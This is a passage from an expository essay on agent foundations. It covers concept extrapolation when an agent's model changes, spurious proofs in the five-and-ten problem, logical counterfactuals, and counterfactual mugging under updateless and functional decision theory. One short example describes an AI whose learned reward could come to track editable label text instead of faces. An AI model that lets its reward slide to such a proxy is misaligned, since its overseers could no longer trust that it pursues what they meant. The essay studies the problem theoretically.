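De Blanc's method rules out stretching the corridor evenly because that would treat the second place as having a one in four chance of being the old left end, which looks different. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict what the robot will see. But if the robot valued each place for how far along the corridor it was, stretching evenly would better preserve what it cared about. The method matches states by how they behave, without using the agent's reasons for valuing them. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models.

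### Concepts with more than one successor

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that some old concepts have only one plausible successor in a new model, while others have several. The concept of energy remained recognisable when physics moved from Newton to relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold.

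Suppose Ann has always valued job security. Every job she has had or considered offered both a permanent contract and a financially sound firm, or neither, so her model has a single variable for security. She now must choose between a permanent contract with a shaky firm and a one-year contract with a sound one. Leaving security aside, the first job is worth 35 to her and the second 30, and security adds 25.

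| What "secure" now means | Permanent contract, shaky firm | One-year contract, sound firm |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent contract | 60 | 30 |
| A sound firm | 35 | 55 |
| Half the value for each | 47.5 | 42.5 |

Her past choices fit all three rows equally well. If she wanted security only so that she could pay her mortgage, she can use her new model to work out which job is more likely to provide a steady income, and recalculate the value of each job from that. She has to choose a translation only if she valued security for its own sake.

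Armstrong describes a similar case in which an AI learns from images of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the labels written on the images. It then gains the ability to change the text, and finds that a picture can have an unsmiling face and the word "happy". Its reward could now depend on the face or on the text. He proposes that when features separate like this, the AI should produce several possible meanings of its reward, and suggests that people could help choose between them. For Ann, that would mean noticing, before she compares the jobs, that "secure" has become ambiguous.

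Armstrong doesn't think any theory shows that extending concepts in this way must succeed or must fail. His example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote those words didn't intend. An agent could avoid the problem by keeping its original concepts and describing every discovery in terms of them. But Ann can't do this with "secure", because her old variable has no value for a permanent contract with a failing firm. If she discovers that she has such a contract, she has to decide what she meant by "secure" before she can say how good her job is, even though the job hasn't changed.

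## Agents that reason about their own rejected actions

Ann's world model can also include Ann. If it is accurate enough, she can work out from it what she is going to do, and supposing that she does anything else contradicts what she knows. Conditioning on moving then fails, as it did after she had declined the offer for good. Imaging requires a possible world in which she moves, but if an agent's choice follows logically from its program, there is no possible world in which the same program chooses differently.

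*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two agents to illustrate why it is hard for an agent to evaluate actions it doesn't take. Alexei is outside the video game he is playing, so he can treat the game as a function and look for the inputs that produce the best outputs. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, and so is her choice. Since she makes only one choice, it isn't clear what it means for that choice to be better than the ones she didn't make.

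### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its environment, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. Its own program is as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y".
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
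3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks safe, because $5 is never more than $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5.

One reason is that in these proofs, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So when the agent takes the $5, "if it takes $10, it gets $10" and "if it takes $10, it gets $0" are both true.

The other reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can express statements about what they themselves can prove. Some statements would come true if anybody proved them. In everyday life, that doesn't make them true, since a rumour that would ruin a bank if people believed it does no harm if nobody does. Löb's theorem says that formal systems are different. If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Writing □X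 for "X is provable":

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent's search will find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true. It won't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
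4. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can follow this reasoning, which means that it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but that claim is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

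The example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each action yields and take the better action. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the correct proofs are very short. But in an equivalent environment that was harder to predict, the correct proofs would be longer and the spurious ones about the same length, so the agent might find a spurious one first.

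Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when this happens for a simple class of agents. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order, which it knows, and records the first one it can prove. His theorem implies that an agent choosing between the two bills takes the $5 if the first payoff it tests for taking the $10 is less than both $5 and the first payoff it tests for taking the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. So an agent that tests $0 first for the $10 and $5 first for the $5 takes the $5, even though its beliefs about the environment are accurate.

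People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who knows he will take the $10 may believe something absurd about the alternative, such as that he would have to be blind to take the $5, but he still takes the $10. The formal agent's equally absurd belief is about the $10, so it takes the $5 and never discovers its mistake.

### Doing what it has proved it won't do

Vladimir Nesov suggested that before the agent evaluates anything, it should check whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, take that action immediately. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe". Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) proves that this rule blocks spurious proofs. Suppose the agent's proof system proved that taking the $10 yields $0. The system can also prove, from the environment's program alone, that taking the $10 yields $10. It could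 then prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the rule would make the agent take it, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't contain the spurious proof.

Slepnev's agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any statement is provable. No computer could do this for every statement. The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice, which Benson-Tilsen describes as sabotaging its self-knowledge. He adds that it isn't clear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule, or how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities. But he also proves that, for his class of agents, a search strategy guarantees the best action only if it tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as the rule. If such an agent ever proved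 that it wouldn't take an action, that action would look as good as possible, and the agent would take it.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that spurious proofs can return through facts correlated with the action. Suppose an agent always imagines a number before choosing it, and a brain scan shows that it will imagine 5 and not 10, but doesn't directly show what it will choose. Assuming that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The two facts together prove that the agent won't choose 10. An agent with a limited search might miss this proof, but an oracle would report that it exists, so an agent with an oracle doesn't have this problem.

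Another option is to give the agent a logic in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the theorem causes contradictions in most standard logics of knowledge and belief once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and constructs two logics that avoid the theorem. But the agent then has to give up at least one of the principles the theorem depends on, such as the principle that if it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

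### Acting at random

An agent is never completely certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. It can therefore condition on an action it expects to reject, but the results may not be sensible. Suppose an agent is sure that it will take the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that a damaged agent would lose the $10 bill 70% of the time. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects only $3. It therefore takes the $5, and only damage could lead it to take the $10, as it believed from the start.

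A better remedy is to make the agent choose at random some of the time, as the learner that had never left its old job needed to do. The agent then learns from experience that taking the $10 yields $10. If it takes the wrong bill once in every hundred choices, it loses 5 cents per choice on average. But it must not be able to predict when it will choose at random, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule close to playing chicken, in which an agent should do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

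Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action when others can foresee it. In their example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's program. If the applicant steals only in rare random experiments, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not mind a single anomaly, so the applicant learns that stealing is profitable. But an applicant with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

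### Supposing a different output

The remaining remedy is a theory of what would follow if the agent's program had a different output. Claims about this are called logical counterfactuals, because their antecedents are logically impossible. Standard theories of conditionals don't help with them. Williamson's *Counterpossibles* defends what it describes as the orthodox view, that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, or at least not false. It attributes the impression that some are false to a fallible rule of thumb. If this view is right, neither "if the agent took the $10, it would get $0" nor "if the agent took the $10, it would get $10" is false, so neither can guide a choice.

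Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build a theory of choice on suppositions of this kind. In their theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Unlike causal decision theory, this approach takes into account that other things may depend on the same function. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's decision function, a different output would also change the prediction, so the agent should take one box, a choice that conditioning also supports.

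In Ann's case, functional theory implies, as causal theory does, that she should stay, because the new firm's condition doesn't depend on how she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that their theory does better than the other two when a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town. Once in town, he would gain nothing by paying, so a hitchhiker who follows either of the other theories wouldn't pay. The driver predicts this and leaves him in the desert.

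These results rely on knowing what would change along with the function's output. This is obvious for an exact copy of the agent, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that nobody has explained how to work it out for a rough model of the agent or for somebody who thinks similarly. In the problem with the two bills, we could avoid the question by asking what the environment would pay other programs that take the $10. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would give the correct values. But an agent that did this would no longer be reasoning about its own program, so it couldn't recognise its copies.

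*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the missing information as an explicit assumption. Game theorists usually ask what a player would gain by changing policy while everybody else's policy stayed the same. The paper instead uses an agreed method of evaluating counterfactuals, under which some players' policies can be functionally related. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With a suitable method, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once, because a player who switched to betrayal would expect the other to switch too. This makes the assumption precise but doesn't establish which method is correct.

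### Paying after tails

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) asks whether an agent should care about something it knows didn't happen. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicted you would hand over $100 on tails. It tells you all this after the coin has landed tails, and asks for the $100. You had no chance to commit beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again.

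| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay if asked** | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but after tails, paying just loses $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays because it does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to doing, even after it learns the outcome.

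One argument for paying is that you should want to be someone who pays, because such people average $4,950. As one commenter on Nesov's post puts it, someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens. The same reasoning applies in less fantastic cases. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and either shows it to Bob or hides it. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she hides every card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. She therefore does better overall by hiding a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents, because hiding low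 cards reduces her loss when she draws a high one.

In a symmetrical version of Nesov's problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. People who pay always end up with $9,900, and people who refuse always end up with nothing. This is a strong reason to be someone who pays. But the case is closer to Newcomb's problem than to Nesov's, because the payer receives the $10,000, whereas in Nesov's version someone who pays after tails ends up $100 poorer.

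The argument for refusing is that the coin has landed and paying can't change anything for the better. It would have been sensible to sign a contract in advance, but that isn't obviously a reason to act as if you had signed one. Another commenter imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is p, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about one third. Defenders of paying reply that Omega is the one you have met. But an updateless agent chooses its policy using its earlier beliefs, so it has to consider how likely it was to meet No-mega.

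### Caring about the heads branch

If you pay because the policy is worth $4,950, you still give the heads branch half the weight, although you know the coin landed tails. This goes further than the kidney example, where what would have happened on tails affected how good it was that Beth received the kidney on heads. Here, the $10,000 doesn't make the actual outcome any better. If it counts at all, it counts as a benefit in a world you know doesn't exist. If you refuse, you weight the value of each branch by your current credence in it, so once you are certain of tails, nothing in the heads branch matters to your choice.

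You can pay without caring about the other branch. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the payment as cooperation with your past self, who would have wanted you to pay. Paying is then like keeping a promise, although in Nesov's case nobody made one.

Abram Demski gives a newer argument for paying in *Coherent Care* (2026). He compares giving advice to somebody who already has certain beliefs with designing a procedure that will make decisions in many situations. A designer judges a procedure by how well it does on average when we put it into the whole problem, including the branches in which the coin lands the other way. The comparison is fair only if the problem is calibrated, meaning that the beliefs it gives the procedure match what really happens to agents that use that procedure. By this standard, the best procedure accepts Omega's deal. (Calibration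 also means that the agent gives zero probability to actions it won't take, so evidential theory again needs some way to evaluate them.)

One reply is that the theories answer different questions, since updateless theory is about the best policy and the others are about the best action. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Will MacAskill but rejects it, because he thinks an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. If you refuse after tails, you work against the purpose you would have had before the toss.

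This argument is convincing if your purpose stays the same whichever way the coin lands. Demski allows for agents that are uncertain about what they should care about, and accepts that if this uncertainty is fine-grained enough, an agent should act only on what it has learned. Someone who cares only about the actual world, whichever it turns out to be, could say she is that kind of agent. She would still have wanted to commit before the toss, but she has no reason to pay afterwards. So the case for paying is much stronger for someone designing an agent, or choosing a policy in advance, than for someone who never committed and now knows the coin landed tails.

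Updateless theory also needs to specify the agent's starting beliefs, because the problem doesn't supply them and a procedure that is optimal for one set may not be optimal for another. Demski considers this a real drawback, especially when an agent's model of the world changes. Ann couldn't have chosen a policy for jobs that offer a contract at an unsound firm before her model distinguished having a contract from the firm being sound.

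### Circles, conventions and lessons

It is still unclear what an agent is doing when it supposes something it knows to be false. Chris Leong, who writes about agent foundations, argues that any answer is unavoidably circular. A sensible agent doesn't expect the world to explode if it posts a comment, because agents with such beliefs would make bad decisions. But showing this requires imagining how those agents would do in various possible worlds, so we must already have decided which worlds are possible. An agent that regards a certain set of worlds as possible will generally find that agents who use the same set do best. Leong accepts this circularity, on the grounds that reasoning has to start somewhere and that evidence can still lead us to revise our starting point.

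Critics object that a circular argument can support almost anything, and that most of us would reject "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000". They also think Leong makes counterfactuals more mysterious than they are. A predictive model gives an output for any input, even one that never occurs. An agent that knows too much about itself can use a simpler model that leaves out its own program, and ask what that model predicts if it takes the $10. People seem to do roughly this. It works well for the two bills, where the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes. In Newcomb's problem, though, leaving out the agent's program also removes the link between the prediction and the choice, so someone still has to decide what the simpler model should contain.

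A more modest view is that counterfactual sentences are conventions for communication. Someone who says "If it hadn't suddenly started to rain, I would have been on time" is telling the listener that the rain delayed them and that they weren't just daydreaming. People understand the sentence without knowing exactly which dry world the speaker has in mind, just as they understand the word "chair" without knowing its exact limits. On this view, an evidential decision theorist can use counterfactuals in conversation and ignore them when choosing. This is plausible for many remarks about the past, but it doesn't help the agent with the two bills, who still needs a value for taking the $10 and can't get one by conditioning on an action it is certain it won't take.

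Counterfactuals may instead be lessons for later choices. Herrmann and colleagues exclude anything the agent believes impossible from what it has to rank. In the discussion of their post, a commenter imagines an agent choosing between rooms A and B, one of which contains $100. It enters A, finds nothing and learns that the money was in B. Then it has to choose between two similar rooms, A′ and B′. The thought "I should have entered B" is useful because the agent can use it to judge B′. If the money is in the corresponding room 80% of the time, B′ is now worth $80 and A′ is worth $20. The agent can work this out by conditioning on what it has learned, without supposing that it entered B. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, likewise argues that counterfactuals direct how people gather evidence and reason from it.

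The commenter concedes that not every counterfactual can be reconstructed this way. Al's wish for a promotion he won't get isn't a lesson about later promotions, and Ann can wonder how moving would have gone even if she never expects another offer. Another commenter asks how the view would handle counterfactual mugging. If Omega will come back, refusing once could teach the agent to adopt a policy of paying. In Nesov's version, there is no next time, so the agent has nothing to learn and no reason to pay.

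To learn from its rejected actions, an agent also needs evidence about what they would have led to. The agent that chose the wrong room later learned what was in the other one, but the agent that has proved that the $10 is worthless takes the $5 every time, gets what it expected, and never sees evidence against its proof.
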